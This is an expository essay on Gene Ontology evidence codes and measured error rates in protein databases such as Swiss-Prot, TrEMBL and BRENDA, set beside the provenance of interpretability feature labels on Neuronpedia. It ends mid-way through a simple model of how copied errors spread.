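The with/from field names the other thing that the inference depended on, and its content varies with the code:

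- For ISS, it is the similar protein.
- For IPI, "Inferred from Physical Interaction", it is the protein's binding partner.
- For IC, it is the GO term from which the curator reasoned. In the table's example, the location "nucleus" would point back to the transcription factor function.
- For IBA, it is a point in a family tree. The entry for ATP6V1C2 has the identifier PTN000015490, as the Gene Ontology Consortium's *Inferred from Biological aspect of Ancestor (IBA)* shows.

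According to *Annotation inferences using phylogenetic trees* (Feuermann, Mi and colleagues, 2010), a reader can start from that point in the tree and find the studied genes whose experiments support the inference. GO does not allow a with/from entry for IDA, presumably because the cited paper contains all the evidence.

A further ISS rule lets a curator copy a term only from a gene that has experimental evidence for that term or a more specific one. Otherwise protein A could get its function from B, and B from A, with no experiment supporting either. Curators do not copy NOT annotations, which record that a protein lacks a function. For example, one worm protein closely resembles the human enzyme leukotriene-A4 hydrolase, but an experiment showed that it cannot carry out the enzyme's reaction. The worm protein's relatives may still be able to, so the NOT annotation stays with that protein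 alone.

Even simple fields need precise definitions. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *With field*, a working page from around 2010, compares how the contributing databases used a vertical bar between two identifiers. At FlyBase, the bar meant that the genes had acted together in one experiment. At dictyBase, the database for a slime mould, it meant that each interaction was independent. The yeast database SGD had not specified a meaning. A program that combined the files would have misread some of them. The Consortium's *GO Annotation File (GAF) 2.2*, which describes the current format, defines a bar as "or" and a comma as "and".

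### Recording a search that found nothing

Most codes describe evidence, but ND ("No biological Data available") is the exception. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *No biological Data available (ND) evidence code* describes it as closer to a code for curation progress than to a method. ND applies to one aspect at a time, so a gene can have a known location and an ND annotation for its function.

An ND annotation always cites a standard GO reference, never a paper, even if a paper reports that nobody knows what the gene does. Its date matters more than the date of an experimental result, because the annotation is only true as of that day. A curator who finds new evidence should remove the annotation. A paper that mentions the gene does not necessarily change its status, because a study linking the gene to a disease, for example, may contain nothing about what the gene's product does.

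Searches also differ in thoroughness. Some groups check only published papers, while others also compare the gene's sequence with known sequences, and GO has a separate reference for the more thorough search. Curators have discussed whether ND belongs among the evidence codes. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Use of ND for root annotations* keeps it because without it a fruitless search would look the same as a missing record.

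### Do the codes rank quality?

GO's older guide, the Gene Ontology Consortium's *Guide to GO Evidence Codes*, last reviewed in 2018, states that "evidence codes cannot be used as a measure of the quality of the annotation", so the list is not a scale with IDA at the top and IEA at the bottom. One code covers methods of differing reliability, and a laboratory can apply a good method badly. The Alliance of Genome Resources' *Special GO terms* repeats the warning for people who use the data.

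The splicing example shows why. An IMP annotation that recorded a downstream effect as a function would be worse than an ISS annotation from a curator who had checked a close match to a well-studied protein. The guide also tells users to consider a code together with its term, since the same experiment may be strong evidence for a location and weak evidence for a function.

GO does treat the groups differently, though. It accepts only experimental annotations as sources for ISS, and it created the high-throughput codes because some types of experiment have known errors. The codes therefore help researchers select annotations, even if they cannot grade them. For instance, a researcher testing a program that predicts function from sequence should leave out the IEA annotations, or she may end up comparing one program's predictions with another's.

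### The Evidence and Conclusion Ontology

Some databases need more than twenty-six codes. Dozens of databases use the Evidence and Conclusion Ontology (ECO), a larger vocabulary of evidence types built like GO. It had 1,941 terms in 2021, up from 1,515 at the previous report (Nadendla, Jackson and colleagues, 2021, *ECO*). In UniProtKB, 98.9% of Swiss-Prot proteins and 99.9% of TrEMBL proteins had annotations with ECO terms.

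ECO records the type of evidence separately from whether a person or a program drew the conclusion, while GO's codes combine the two. Every type of evidence in ECO, such as "protein BLAST evidence" (a match found by a widely used sequence search program), has one child term for manual assertion and another for automatic assertion. GO's IDA code corresponds to the ECO term "direct assay evidence used in manual assertion". In GO, the same sequence match could be ISS if a curator had checked it and IEA if nobody had, so a reader who sees IEA knows that nobody reviewed the annotation but not what kind of evidence supports it.

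ECO mostly grows when its users request terms. DisProt, a database of proteins without a fixed shape, needed names for the laboratory methods that detect such proteins, and its curators worked with ECO's editors to add 48 terms. The editors have also removed terms. They retired "protein assay evidence" because it could cover any test that involved a protein, so it grouped very different kinds of evidence.

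Databases that use ECO's detailed terms have to convert them to GO's codes when they submit annotations to GO. A program used to do this by following each term up the graph to the nearest term with a GO code. When editors moved terms to better places in the graph, the program began converting some terms to the wrong code. Since September 2021, the GO code has been a separate property of each ECO term, so editors can rearrange the graph without changing the conversion.

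### What Neuronpedia records about a label

Neuronpedia already stores some information about where its labels come from. For example, its page for feature 90150, in a dictionary of 131K features for layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, gives the label "references to schema and schema-related concepts in data management". (A schema is a plan of how a database or file arranges its contents.) Under the label, the page lists the labelling method ("oai_token-act-pair"), the labelling model (gpt-4o-mini) and the user who triggered the labelling (a bot).

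The method's name works like a GO reference, because each method has its own page. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* credits the method to OpenAI, with changes by Johnny Lin, and links to the code, but it points to the default instructions in the main copy, which can change. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, on a method that Neuronpedia wrote, links to a fixed version of the code, so a reader can see exactly which instructions the labelling model received.

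It helps to know which model wrote a label, because models disagree. Three models used the OpenAI method on feature 3553 of a dictionary for Google's Gemma 2B:

- gpt-4o-mini: "statements or discussions related to economic agreements or negotiations"
- gpt-4-turbo: "words related to specific locations or proper nouns", with countrysides and cities among the examples
- gpt-4o: "names of places or locations"

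The last two labels are similar, but the first has little to do with them. The passage beside all three contains the journal title *Science of the Total Environment*, which fits none of them well. gpt-4o and gpt-4-turbo agreed that another feature responds to small and medium-sized businesses. Neuronpedia keeps the competing labels and the names of the models, but readers have to examine the evidence themselves to choose between the labels.

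Some labels also have a score for how well a language model can use them to predict the feature's activity. The page for each scoring method, such as Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz*, lists the formula, the author and the number of passages in the test. The page for feature 90150 shows no score.

The page also has no field for whether a person has reviewed the label. It shows the name of whoever triggered the labelling, but that user may never have read the result. It doesn't list the passages that the labelling model read, so it has no equivalent of the with/from field.

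The page also has no field for interventions, which Neuronpedia calls steering. Neuronpedia saves the results of users' steering runs so that a page loads faster the next time, but other people cannot browse those runs unless the user shares the link. Some of the missing evidence may therefore already be in Neuronpedia's database, where readers of the feature's page cannot find it. Neuronpedia does not store one-off tests of whether a feature is active on a given text.

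Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* requires researchers who upload their own features to give only a number for each feature and examples of text with the feature's activity on each token. Researchers can also upload graphs of how features influence one another. Each point in a graph must have a label, but the label is only a piece of text, such as the format's example, "my label for this feature". Uploaders can also give the graph's creator, the software version and the date, but these are optional and apply to the whole graph.

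### Proposals, but no standard

Nobody appears to have published a standard set of evidence codes for feature labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes a general lack of shared evaluation methods. It also notes that researchers often report results on carefully selected examples, a practice that GO's guidance on high-throughput experiments warns curators about. Several papers from 2026 propose partial remedies.

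*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) comes closest to a record format. It calls for guidelines under which researchers would express every claim about how a network works in the same format, listing the components, the links between them, the interventions and the measured outcomes. They would publish these in a machine-readable form so that a program could recompute the scores. If researchers could not follow the guidelines, for example because a method would not run on their model, the claim would include an estimate of its uncertainty. The field has yet to write these guidelines, and the proposal concerns claims in papers more than the millions of labels in a catalogue.

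Two other papers address how much evidence a claim needs. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should disclose the assumptions behind causal claims, and audits ten papers, three of them on sparse autoencoders. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) covers attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. Under its standard, even if a head matters to the model's behaviour and a researcher can read some piece of information from its activity, she should run an intervention matched to the claim before naming the head after that information. GO has a similar rule. If a paper calls a protein a transcription factor but shows only that it binds DNA, the curator annotates only the DNA binding.

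*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes something much like a trial of evidence codes. It compares the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the strength of the methods behind them, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", which runs from observing, through intervening, to reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. Language models classified the claims, and when people checked 43 of them against the original papers, 84% needed no correction. That may be accurate enough for a survey of the literature, but a catalogue could avoid these errors by having contributors record the evidence type when they add a label.

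### An illustrative record

The codes below are an illustration and not a proposal from the literature.

| Code | Basis for the label | Closest GO code |
|---|---|---|
| EX | The labeller read passages on which the feature was active | IEP |
| SC | A model used the label to predict the feature's activity, and got a score | None |
| GT | The tester wrote new passages, or had a model generate them, and measured the feature on them | IDA |
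| IV | The tester changed the feature's activity and observed the output | IMP |
| CP | The labeller copied the label from another feature | ISS |
| HR | A person read the evidence and agreed with the label | None |

EX is like IEP because both rest only on observations of when the feature or gene is active. Following ECO, the record below puts HR, which is not a type of evidence, in its own column, so that a reviewed label still shows what its evidence was.

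The record is for feature 90150. Only line 1 is real. The other three show what testing might produce.

| Line | Statement | Aspect | Code | Reference | With/from | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "references to schema and schema-related concepts in data management" | Activation | EX | oai_token-act-pair, gpt-4o-mini | Not recorded | None |
| 2 | The same | Activation | SC | eleuther_fuzz, score 0.90 | The 200 test passages | None |
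| 3 | The word "schema" in any subject | Activation | GT | Tester's report | 300 new passages about databases, web files and psychology | HR, a second researcher |
| 4 | NOT "promotes text about databases" | Effect | IV | Steering run | The prompts and strengths in the saved run | HR, a second researcher |

Psychologists use "schema" for a pattern of thought that people apply to new situations. If the feature were just as active on passages about these patterns, the original label would be too narrow. The score in line 2 could still be high, because most ordinary text containing "schema" may well be about databases. A curator who saw line 3 could then withdraw the first two lines.

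GO's curators do not use NOT for an inconclusive experiment, and an intervention that changed nothing might only have been too weak. The tester should therefore enter line 4 only if the same run clearly changed the model's output in some other way. She also has to watch for the equivalent of the splicing mistake, because a very strong push on one feature can disrupt everything that later layers do, and she may learn little about the feature's normal role from the resulting text.

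The codes do not form a ranking here either. The intervention in line 4 is a more elaborate test than reading passages, but it tests what the feature does once active, so it provides no evidence for line 3, which is about what activates the feature.

GO's rule against circular inference would also apply. If a researcher found a feature with nearly the same direction in another dictionary, she could copy line 3 to it with the code CP and the identifier of feature 90150 in the with/from field, but she could not copy line 1, because nobody had tested it. Nearly all the labels in today's catalogues are untested, like line 1, so at first there would be very little to copy.

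## How many labels in gene databases are wrong?

An evidence code records how a curator or a program arrived at an annotation, but not how likely the annotation is to be right. Estimating that likelihood requires checking a sample of annotations against a more reliable source, which most proteins don't have.

Early estimates avoided this problem by comparing several groups' work on the same genome. *ENZYMAP*, a 2014 paper on changes to enzyme labels, summarises two of them. In the first, three groups had annotated the genes of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with a very small genome, and their disagreements implied error rates of 7% to 15%. The second counted discrepancies within sets of similar proteins and estimated the rate for the same bacterium at 4% to 40%. Both methods give only a lower limit, because groups that agree may have made the same mistake.

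### A test with known answers

Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, studied only proteins whose function biologists already understood well. They chose 37 enzyme families from a hand-curated collection, the Structure-Function Linkage Database. Enzymes suit a test of annotation accuracy because an enzyme's function is usually one chemical reaction, which a curator can define exactly.

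The 37 families belong to six superfamilies. The members of a family are homologous and carry out the same reaction in the same way. A superfamily is a wider group whose members share some chemistry but carry out different reactions. Mandelate racemase and fuconate dehydratase, for example, are two families in the enolase superfamily. They carry out different reactions, but their sequences are similar enough that a program can mislabel one as the other.

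In February 2006 Schnoes and colleagues downloaded four databases. Two were Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL. The third was GenBank NR, an American archive that keeps whatever label the submitting laboratory supplied, and the fourth was KEGG, a database of metabolic pathways. They found 7,255 sequences labelled with one of the 37 functions and put each through four checks:

1. Does the sequence fit the pattern of the superfamily?
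2. Does it fit the pattern of the particular family named in the label?
3. Does it have the amino acids that the reaction needs?
4. Does it fit the family pattern well enough, scoring at least as high as the lowest-scoring confirmed member?

Each pattern is a hidden Markov model, a position-by-position statistical summary of the known members' sequences. A label counted as wrong if it failed any check.

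In NR, TrEMBL and KEGG, the average error rate for a superfamily ranged from 5% to 63%. The terpene cyclases had the lowest rates and the haloacid dehalogenases the highest, at over 60%. The enolases had rates of 22% to 24% in all three databases. In Swiss-Prot, the average was zero or very close to zero for four of the six superfamilies, though a few individual families had high error rates.

Error rates varied widely between families within one superfamily. In NR, none of the labels for fuconate dehydratase were wrong, compared with 90% of those for mandelate racemase. Ten of the 37 families had error rates above 80% in at least one database. Schnoes and colleagues found no correlation between a family's error rate and its size, the size of its superfamily, or the variety of its sequences.

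The fourth check is the easiest to dispute, since a genuine but unusual member of a family could score below every confirmed member. Schnoes and colleagues therefore repeated the NR analysis with two looser cutoffs. The error rates fell somewhat, but in most families most of the labels first judged wrong were still judged wrong. The team also searched the literature for experiments that contradicted their verdicts, and found them for 6 of the 1,155 entries they had judged wrong in NR and Swiss-Prot. Laboratories had characterised 27 more of the proteins since the analysis, and the four checks had classified 26 of them correctly.

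The test seems to have been accurate, but the sample was not typical, because superfamilies with several different reactions are harder to annotate than most proteins. Schnoes and colleagues warn against applying their rates to whole databases. The rates also depend on how hedged labels were treated. The study left out labels containing "-like" or "homolog", which do not commit to a reaction, but counted labels with words such as "putative" or "probable" as firm statements.

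### The soybean protein

One wrong entry in NR was a soybean protein labelled "lactoylglutathione lyase". This is another name for glyoxalase I, an enzyme that helps cells get rid of a toxic by-product of breaking down sugar.

The sequence failed the first check because it fitted none of the models in the Structure-Function Linkage Database. It instead fitted the patterns for both halves of a different enzyme, glutathione transferase, which attaches the small molecule glutathione to other substances. Schnoes and colleagues then found a paper from 2000 in which a laboratory had tested the protein in the NR entry and shown that it was a glutathione transferase. The laboratory had also isolated the real soybean glyoxalase I, which comes from another gene.

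The right answer had been in print for about six years when Schnoes and colleagues downloaded the databases. Swiss-Prot's entry for the same protein, P46417, had the same wrong label. A curator's review had not corrected it, perhaps because nobody went back to the entry after the new paper appeared.

### Labels that are too specific

The soybean protein's label is an obvious error because the protein belongs to a different superfamily. Most errors in NR were less obvious. In 85% of them, the label was more specific than the evidence supported, which biologists call overprediction.

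Schnoes and colleagues counted two situations as overprediction. In the first, a sequence fits the superfamily but not the family in its label. For example, one NR entry labelled "mandelate racemase" did not fit the mandelate racemase model, but it scored above the cutoff for fuconate dehydratase and had all the amino acids that fuconate dehydratase needs. In the second, a sequence fits the family in its label only weakly. One entry labelled "galactonate dehydratase" scored 126.6 against that family's model, while the lowest-scoring confirmed member scored 843.6. The entry was probably a gluconate dehydratase, which works on a different sugar acid.

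The other 15% of errors were either cases like the soybean protein or proteins that lacked an amino acid needed for their labelled function. One supposed enzyme, for instance, had a histidine where the reaction requires a lysine.

An overpredicted label is partly right. The "mandelate racemase" does belong to the enolase superfamily, so a label that named only the superfamily would have been true. On GO's graph, the overpredicted label would be on the right branch but one level too specific. Schnoes and colleagues recommend labelling a protein only as specifically as the evidence supports, as the Structure-Function Linkage Database does. The drawback is that many proteins would then have only a general label, and a biologist studying a new genome would learn less from the database.

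Some labels become too specific because somebody drops a word. Pfam, a collection of protein patterns, had a pattern named "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme", which covers many members of the enolase superfamily. Databases copied the name onto individual proteins without saying that it came from a pattern. A reader would assume that these enzymes carry out both reactions, but no enzyme in the superfamily does. Schnoes and colleagues did not count these labels as errors because their checks did not cover them.

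The label on feature 15291 mentions machine learning. If the feature turned out to be active on explanations of any kind, that label would be an overprediction in the same sense. Language models make this mistake with proteins. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) lists "unsupported specificity" among the recurring errors of a model trained to describe proteins from their sequences.

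### More errors each year

Schnoes and colleagues also sorted the NR entries by the year laboratories submitted them. Almost none of the sequences from 1993 had wrong labels, compared with about 40% of those from 2005. The number of submissions also grew, but that alone would not change the proportion.

Few errors were being fixed, so the trend is unlikely to come from old errors having had longer to be corrected. When Schnoes and colleagues rechecked a random sample of 111 of the 1,112 wrong entries in NR, 107 (96%) had the same label as before, three had a corrected label, and one no longer had a label. This check came less than four years after the download, so it shows that corrections were slow, not that the errors are permanent. A likelier cause of the trend is that programs were copying labels from entries that were already wrong, which the next section covers.

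### Estimating errors in curated GO annotations

GO covers all kinds of protein, so a test built on 37 enzyme families is weak evidence about GO as a whole. Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007), in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, estimated the error rate statistically, without relying on known answers. They took curated GO annotations, leaving out the purely electronic ones, and compared each protein with similar proteins in the database.

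For each pair, they calculated how many of the similar protein's GO terms the first protein also had:

P = matching terms ÷ all terms on the similar protein

Two similar proteins can have different terms because they really do different things or because an annotation is wrong. To separate the two causes, Jones and colleagues replaced a random share of the terms with deliberate errors, from 2% up to 40%, and watched P fall. It fell in a nearly straight line:

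P = B − s × (share of added errors)

B is the value of P before they added any errors, and s is the steepness of the line. They then estimated M, the value that P would have if the database contained no errors at all. The gap between M and B should come from the errors that were already there, so

existing error rate = (M − B) ÷ s

The estimated error rate was about 49% for annotations that curators had inferred from sequence similarity (the code ISS). For these, M was 0.442, B was 0.305 and s was 0.282, so (M − B) ÷ s = 0.137 ÷ 0.282. The estimate was 13% to 18% for annotations with other codes, and 28% to 30% for all curated annotations together.

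The result depends on M, which nobody can observe, so Jones and colleagues estimated it in two ways. First, they assumed that any pair with at least one term in common would match completely if there were no errors. Second, they took pairs of UniProt proteins and assumed that their annotations contained no errors. The two methods gave similar values, which is reassuring, but the first assumption is too strong. Two similar proteins can easily share one function and differ in another, and the method would count that difference as an error.

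The method also counts only exact matches. If one protein has the term "protein kinase activity" and its relative has "protein serine/threonine kinase activity", both annotations may be true, but they count as a mismatch. The 49% estimate also depends on extrapolating beyond the 40% of errors that Jones and colleagues added, and it rose when they compared only closer relatives. The absolute rates are therefore uncertain. The gap between similarity-based annotations and the others is probably more trustworthy because it is about threefold. Jones and colleagues advised against copying from an ISS annotation to another protein, and GO's current rules prohibit this.

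### Testing an enzyme class in the laboratory

Rembeza and Engqvist (2021), in *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, directly tested proteins from one class in BRENDA, an enzyme database that imports its predicted labels from UniProt. BRENDA groups enzymes by Enzyme Commission (EC) number, a four-part code for the reaction. The class they chose, EC 1.1.3.15, covers enzymes that oxidise small acids such as glycolate and lactate and pass the electrons to oxygen.

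In 2017 the class had 1,058 distinct sequences, and only 17 of them had experimental support. Fourteen of the 17 came from eukaryotes (the group that includes plants and animals), although over 90% of the class was bacterial. Four in five sequences shared less than 25% of their amino acids with the most similar of the 17, which is well below the level at which biologists trust that two proteins share a function.

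Rembeza and Engqvist chose 122 sequences from across the class and put synthetic genes for them into the bacterium *E. coli* to make the proteins. Only 65 of the proteins dissolved, which the assay required. They tested these 65 on six acids.

- 24 had the domain (a distinct section of the protein) that every confirmed member of the class has. Of these, 14 were active.
- 41 lacked that domain. Six of them worked on only one of the acids, L-2-hydroxyglutarate, which is unusual for the class. The rest were inactive or showed no consistent pattern.

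Follow-up tests revealed four other activities among the proteins without the domain. All four came from dehydrogenases, enzymes that pass electrons to something other than oxygen.

Rembeza and Engqvist inferred from these results that at least 78% of the class was misannotated, because 78% of its 1,058 sequences lacked the usual domain. It is reasonable to extend the result from 41 assayed proteins to about 800 that nobody assayed, but the 78% isn't a measurement. An inactive protein is also weak evidence of misannotation by itself, because a protein made in *E. coli* may fold incorrectly. Proteins that turned out to do a different job are stronger evidence.

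By 2019 the class had grown to 1,659 sequences, but the number with the usual domain had fallen by 11, and the estimated error rate had risen to 87%. Rembeza and Engqvist could only guess at how the errors began. Some may have started when biologists discovered L-2-hydroxyglutarate dehydrogenase and mistook it for an oxidase. Another possible source was a change to the vocabulary, when EC 1.1.3.1, an old class that included a misidentified *E. coli* enzyme, became part of 1.1.3.15.

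The errors here also differed in type from those in NR. Most of the mislabelled sequences, like the soybean protein, did not belong to the right superfamily. Overprediction accounts for 85% of errors in the 37 families that Schnoes and colleagues studied, but it evidently isn't the main error everywhere.

Rembeza and Engqvist then looked at all of BRENDA, taking one representative from each group of near-identical sequences, about 5.3 million in total. Some 18% shared less than 25% of their sequence with any characterised enzyme in their class, and a similar proportion had different domains from the characterised enzymes. Among lipases, the proportion with such low sequence similarity was 55%. These labels are doubtful but not necessarily wrong, because unrelated proteins sometimes evolve to catalyse the same reaction, and one EC number covers them all.

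### Why Swiss-Prot seems both excellent and terrible

Jones and colleagues thought that GO's error rate of 28% to 30% compared well with Swiss-Prot's, which they cited as 33% to 43%. That higher figure is not really an error rate for Swiss-Prot, so it does not contradict Schnoes and colleagues' estimate of near zero.

In *Mining sequence annotation databanks for association patterns* (2005), Artamonova, Frishman and colleagues used software to find rules that hold for nearly all Swiss-Prot entries. For example, proteins with the keywords "DNA-binding" and "Activator" almost always have "Transcription regulation" as well. The software then flagged exceptions to rules that held at least 97% of the time. Swiss-Prot's curators corrected 23.5% of these exceptions within the next few releases. An expert annotator examined 350 of the uncorrected exceptions and judged 24.7% of them to be errors.

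The estimated error rate was about 41% among exceptions to most rules, about 33% among exceptions to rules that connect two names for the same thing, such as the keyword "Lipoprotein" and the feature "LIPID", and about 43% among exceptions to all the rules together. These rates apply only to the exceptions, which the software had picked out because they looked suspicious. *Applying negative rule mining to improve genome annotation* (Artamonova, Frishman and Frishman, 2007) also describes the earlier result as errors among exceptions. The rates can't be converted into a share of entries, because one protein can break hundreds of rules, and the highest count was 409.

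The errors also differed in kind. Of those that the annotator verified in Swiss-Prot, only 14% were false statements, and the rest were omissions. For instance, entry P34641 lacked the keyword "Transmembrane", although a program predicted five segments that cross a membrane. Schnoes and colleagues checked only whether the function in a label was correct, so they would not have counted a missing keyword.

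Artamonova and colleagues ran the same analysis on PEDANT, a database that software annotates without review. About 68% of the exceptions there were errors, and only 30% of the errors were omissions. The software tended to claim too much, rather than leave things out as curators tended to do. This agrees with what Schnoes and colleagues found.

| Study | What counted as an error | Standard of truth | Result |
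|---|---|---|---|
| Schnoes and colleagues | A label for the wrong reaction, or one too specific for the sequence | Models of 37 well-studied enzyme families | Near zero for most families in Swiss-Prot; superfamily averages of 5–63% in automated databases |
| Artamonova and colleagues | A false or missing keyword or feature | An expert's judgement and Swiss-Prot's own corrections | About 43% of flagged exceptions in Swiss-Prot |
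| Jones and colleagues | A GO term that a similar protein lacks, after a correction for real differences | A statistical estimate of an error-free database | 13–18% for most curated annotations; 49% for similarity-based ones |
| Rembeza and Engqvist | A protein unlikely to carry out its labelled reaction | Assays of 65 proteins, extended by domain | At least 78% of one enzyme class |

A single error rate for a feature catalogue would be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a feature is active only on plural nouns in algebra and its label is "plural nouns". The label would count as an error if the rate included missing detail, but not if it included only false statements.

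### Do the old rates still apply?

The databases have changed a lot since these studies. Biologists knew of about six million protein sequences in 2007, according to Artamonova and colleagues. A 2023 review, *Enzyme function and evolution through the lens of bioinformatics*, put UniProtKB at over 246 million. UniProt has since removed some entries, but nearly all of today's entries were added after Schnoes and colleagues took their sample. The family rules now used to annotate TrEMBL work much like the second check in the 2009 test. They should reduce overprediction, but nobody appears to have repeated the test.

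The closest thing to a recent measurement is a re-check of the proteins in EC 1.1.3.15. In *Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN*, Ayres, Munsamy and colleagues (2025) applied their prediction program to the BRENDA sequences from 2017 and 2019. For 86% of the 2017 sequences and 90% of the 2019 sequences, the program did not assign the expected EC number. These figures are close to the 78% and 87% that Rembeza and Engqvist had inferred were mislabelled. The agreement supports the earlier result, but it comes from a program rather than new assays, and it covers no sequences added after 2019.

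Other recent work concerns different problems. *Chimeric mis-annotations of genes remain pervasive in eukaryotic non-model organisms* (2025) is about software that mistakes neighbouring genes for one long gene. A function label on such an entry describes a protein that no cell makes, so even a perfect test of labels would miss the mistake in the gene itself. *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* (2022) notes that annotation programs often calculate how confident they are in a label, but databases rarely store the result. Users therefore have to rely mostly on published error rates, which are old. *GRIMM* (2026), a paper on predicting enzyme function, still cites the 2009 study as its evidence that TrEMBL has more errors than Swiss-Prot.

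Reviewed entries are probably much more reliable than unreviewed ones, because every comparison has pointed that way. The error rate for TrEMBL as a whole was unknown in 2009 and still is. The rates for single families varied from 0% to 90% with no visible pattern, so a biologist who wants to know how far to trust the labels in one family would have to check that family herself.

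## How does a wrong label spread through a database?

The rise in wrong labels that Schnoes and colleagues measured in NR between 1993 and 2005 probably came from copying. To label a new protein, a program looks for a similar protein that already has a label and copies that label. If the label is wrong, the new one probably will be too, and the new entry can then become the source for others.

### Copying from the best match

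The simplest form of annotation transfer copies the label of the closest match. It works roughly as follows:

1. A laboratory sequences a genome. Software picks out the stretches that look like genes and translates them into protein sequences.
2. A search program compares each protein with the entries in a database and ranks the matches by similarity.
3. If the best match is close enough, the software copies its name to the new protein, often with its enzyme number and GO terms.
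4. The laboratory submits the labelled genome to an archive such as GenBank. Other databases build their protein entries from the archive, and another laboratory's search may later pick the new protein as its best match.

Step 2 compares only sequences, so a high score is good evidence that two proteins are homologous but weaker evidence that they do the same job.

Most new proteins got their labels from top matches of this kind when Brown and Sjölander (2006), in *Functional Classification Using Phylogenomic Inference*, examined more than 300,000 UniProt proteins. Only 3% of the labelled proteins had experimental support, not counting those with labels such as "hypothetical" and "unknown". The proportion was about the same for enzymes in 2017, when about 7,000 of the 214,000 UniProt proteins with a unique enzyme number had experimental support, according to a count cited by Pop, Attwood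 and colleagues (2025) in *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence*. They think that software often copies labels from entries that were also labelled by software, because so few other entries exist. They have not measured this, and they note that hardly anyone has studied the question.

### How a close match can mislead

Gene duplication is the classic source of wrong labels. If a database contains only the copy that has taken on a new function, a search with a protein that has the old function will still find it, and the software will copy the wrong label. Brown and Sjölander give the example of a family of small proteins related to scorpion toxins. They all share the same basic fold, but plants and insects use theirs to defend against infection, while scorpions use theirs as venom.

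Many proteins consist of several domains, so two proteins can match in one domain and differ in the rest. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* (Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis, 2015) traces a case in fungi. An entry released in May 2010 describes a single long protein in which a component of the nuclear pore (the channel into the cell's nucleus) is joined to aconitase, a metabolic enzyme. Promponas and colleagues found no sign in the available sequencing data that the two parts belong together, and blame a mistake in assembling the genome. Between November 2012 and April 2014, laboratories submitted four more entries for the pore protein from other fungi. None of the four resembles aconitase, but all four have "aconitase" in their descriptions.

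Sometimes two proteins match without being homologous. Many proteins begin with a signal peptide, a short water-repelling stretch that directs them out of the cell. These stretches resemble each other because they all have to repel water, not because they have a common ancestor. *More Than 1,001 Problems with Protein Domain Databases* (Wong, Maurer-Stroh and Eisenhaber, 2010) describes a search in which the fungal protein Alt a 1 gave an apparently significant match to a Pfam pattern for bacterial proteins that bind dissolved substances. The two had only a signal peptide in common.

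Wong and colleagues then looked for such stretches in the Pfam release of the time. Of its 10,340 patterns, 8,403 had enough example sequences to test statistically. They flagged 1,214 of these for including a signal peptide or a similar stretch that crosses a membrane. For a set of patterns they had validated, at least 2.1% to 13.6% of the Pfam matches recorded in another protein database looked unjustified. Many annotation rules depend on patterns like these, though the figures describe Pfam around 2008 and may not hold for later releases.

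Software can also misread a label that is deliberately vague. EC numbers run from general to specific, and a dash means the rest is unspecified. *Comprehensive annotation of the enzymes of Drosophila melanogaster* gives the example of EC 2.7.1.11, which is the enzyme 6-phosphofructokinase, and 2.7.1.-, which covers any enzyme that transfers a phosphate group to an alcohol group. A curator who knows only the general type of reaction can honestly use the second number.

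Curators had avoided overprediction by giving some genes partial numbers such as 1.1.1.-, but Green and Karp (2005), in *Genome Annotation Errors in Pathway Databases Due to Semantic Ambiguity*, found that KEGG and two other databases treated the dash as part of the name and linked any gene and reaction that shared the number. KEGG had 17 reactions numbered 1.1.1.-, and it assigned a group of three genes from the bacterium *E. coli* to 15 of them, although experiments had already shown a single function for two of the genes. Green and Karp found the error in 6.8% of KEGG's links between *E. coli* genes and reactions. According to *ENZYMAP*, 58 of the 135 *E. coli* genes with a partial number had wrong reactions.

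### When the source is itself a copy

It is usually hard to prove that one wrong label came from another, because two laboratories can make the same mistake independently. A spelling mistake is easier to trace. Promponas and colleagues found 99 protein entries whose descriptions contained "putaitve", a misspelling of "putative". When they compared the sequences, 62 of the proteins fell into eight groups of similar proteins. Software probably copied the misspelling from one protein to another in many of these cases.

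Six of the eight groups came from a single genome project, so much of the copying may have happened within that project's software rather than between databases. Curators have corrected many of the early misspelled entries, but in 2022 *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* counted 83 records that still had "putaitve" in GenBank and 46 in RefSeq, a collection of reference sequences built largely from GenBank.

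A wrong enzyme number can do more harm than a misspelling because it can lead someone to design a bad experiment. In *Ureidoglycolate hydrolase, amidohydrolase, lyase*, Percudani, Carnevali and Puggioni (2013) traced one such error over 20 years. The error concerns ureidoglycolate, a molecule that forms when cells break down components of DNA. One enzyme splits it to release urea, and another splits it to release ammonia.

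In 1991, biologists published the sequence of the yeast gene for the urea enzyme and called the enzyme "ureidoglycolate hydrolase". In 1992, the Enzyme Commission made this the official name of the ammonia enzyme, which others had discovered in soybeans. In October 1993, Swiss-Prot's entry for the yeast protein had the ammonia enzyme's number, EC 3.5.3.19. The yeast paper gave no enzyme number, so the curator seems to have chosen one from the name.

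Software then copied the number to thousands of similar genes, including the gene for AllA, the *E. coli* version of the protein. Some years later, a group worked out AllA's three-dimensional structure, and their paper gave the ammonia reaction listed in the databases. Databases then cited that paper as evidence for the number.

Percudani and colleagues mixed AllA with ureidoglycolate and detected no ammonia. When they added urease, an enzyme that breaks urea down into ammonia, ammonia appeared, so AllA must have been releasing urea. In 2013 most of the databases they checked still had the wrong number, although a few earlier papers had described the enzyme correctly.

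### A simplified model of copying

The arithmetic below shows how much copying labels from earlier copies could matter. It uses a simplified model that does not describe any real database.

Suppose a database starts with n₀ entries, all correct, and grows to N entries. Each new entry copies its label from an existing entry chosen at random. Copying introduces an error with probability e, and nobody corrects the errors. A new label is correct only if its source was correct and copying introduced no error. If c is the share of correct labels so far, the new label is correct with probability c × (1 − e).

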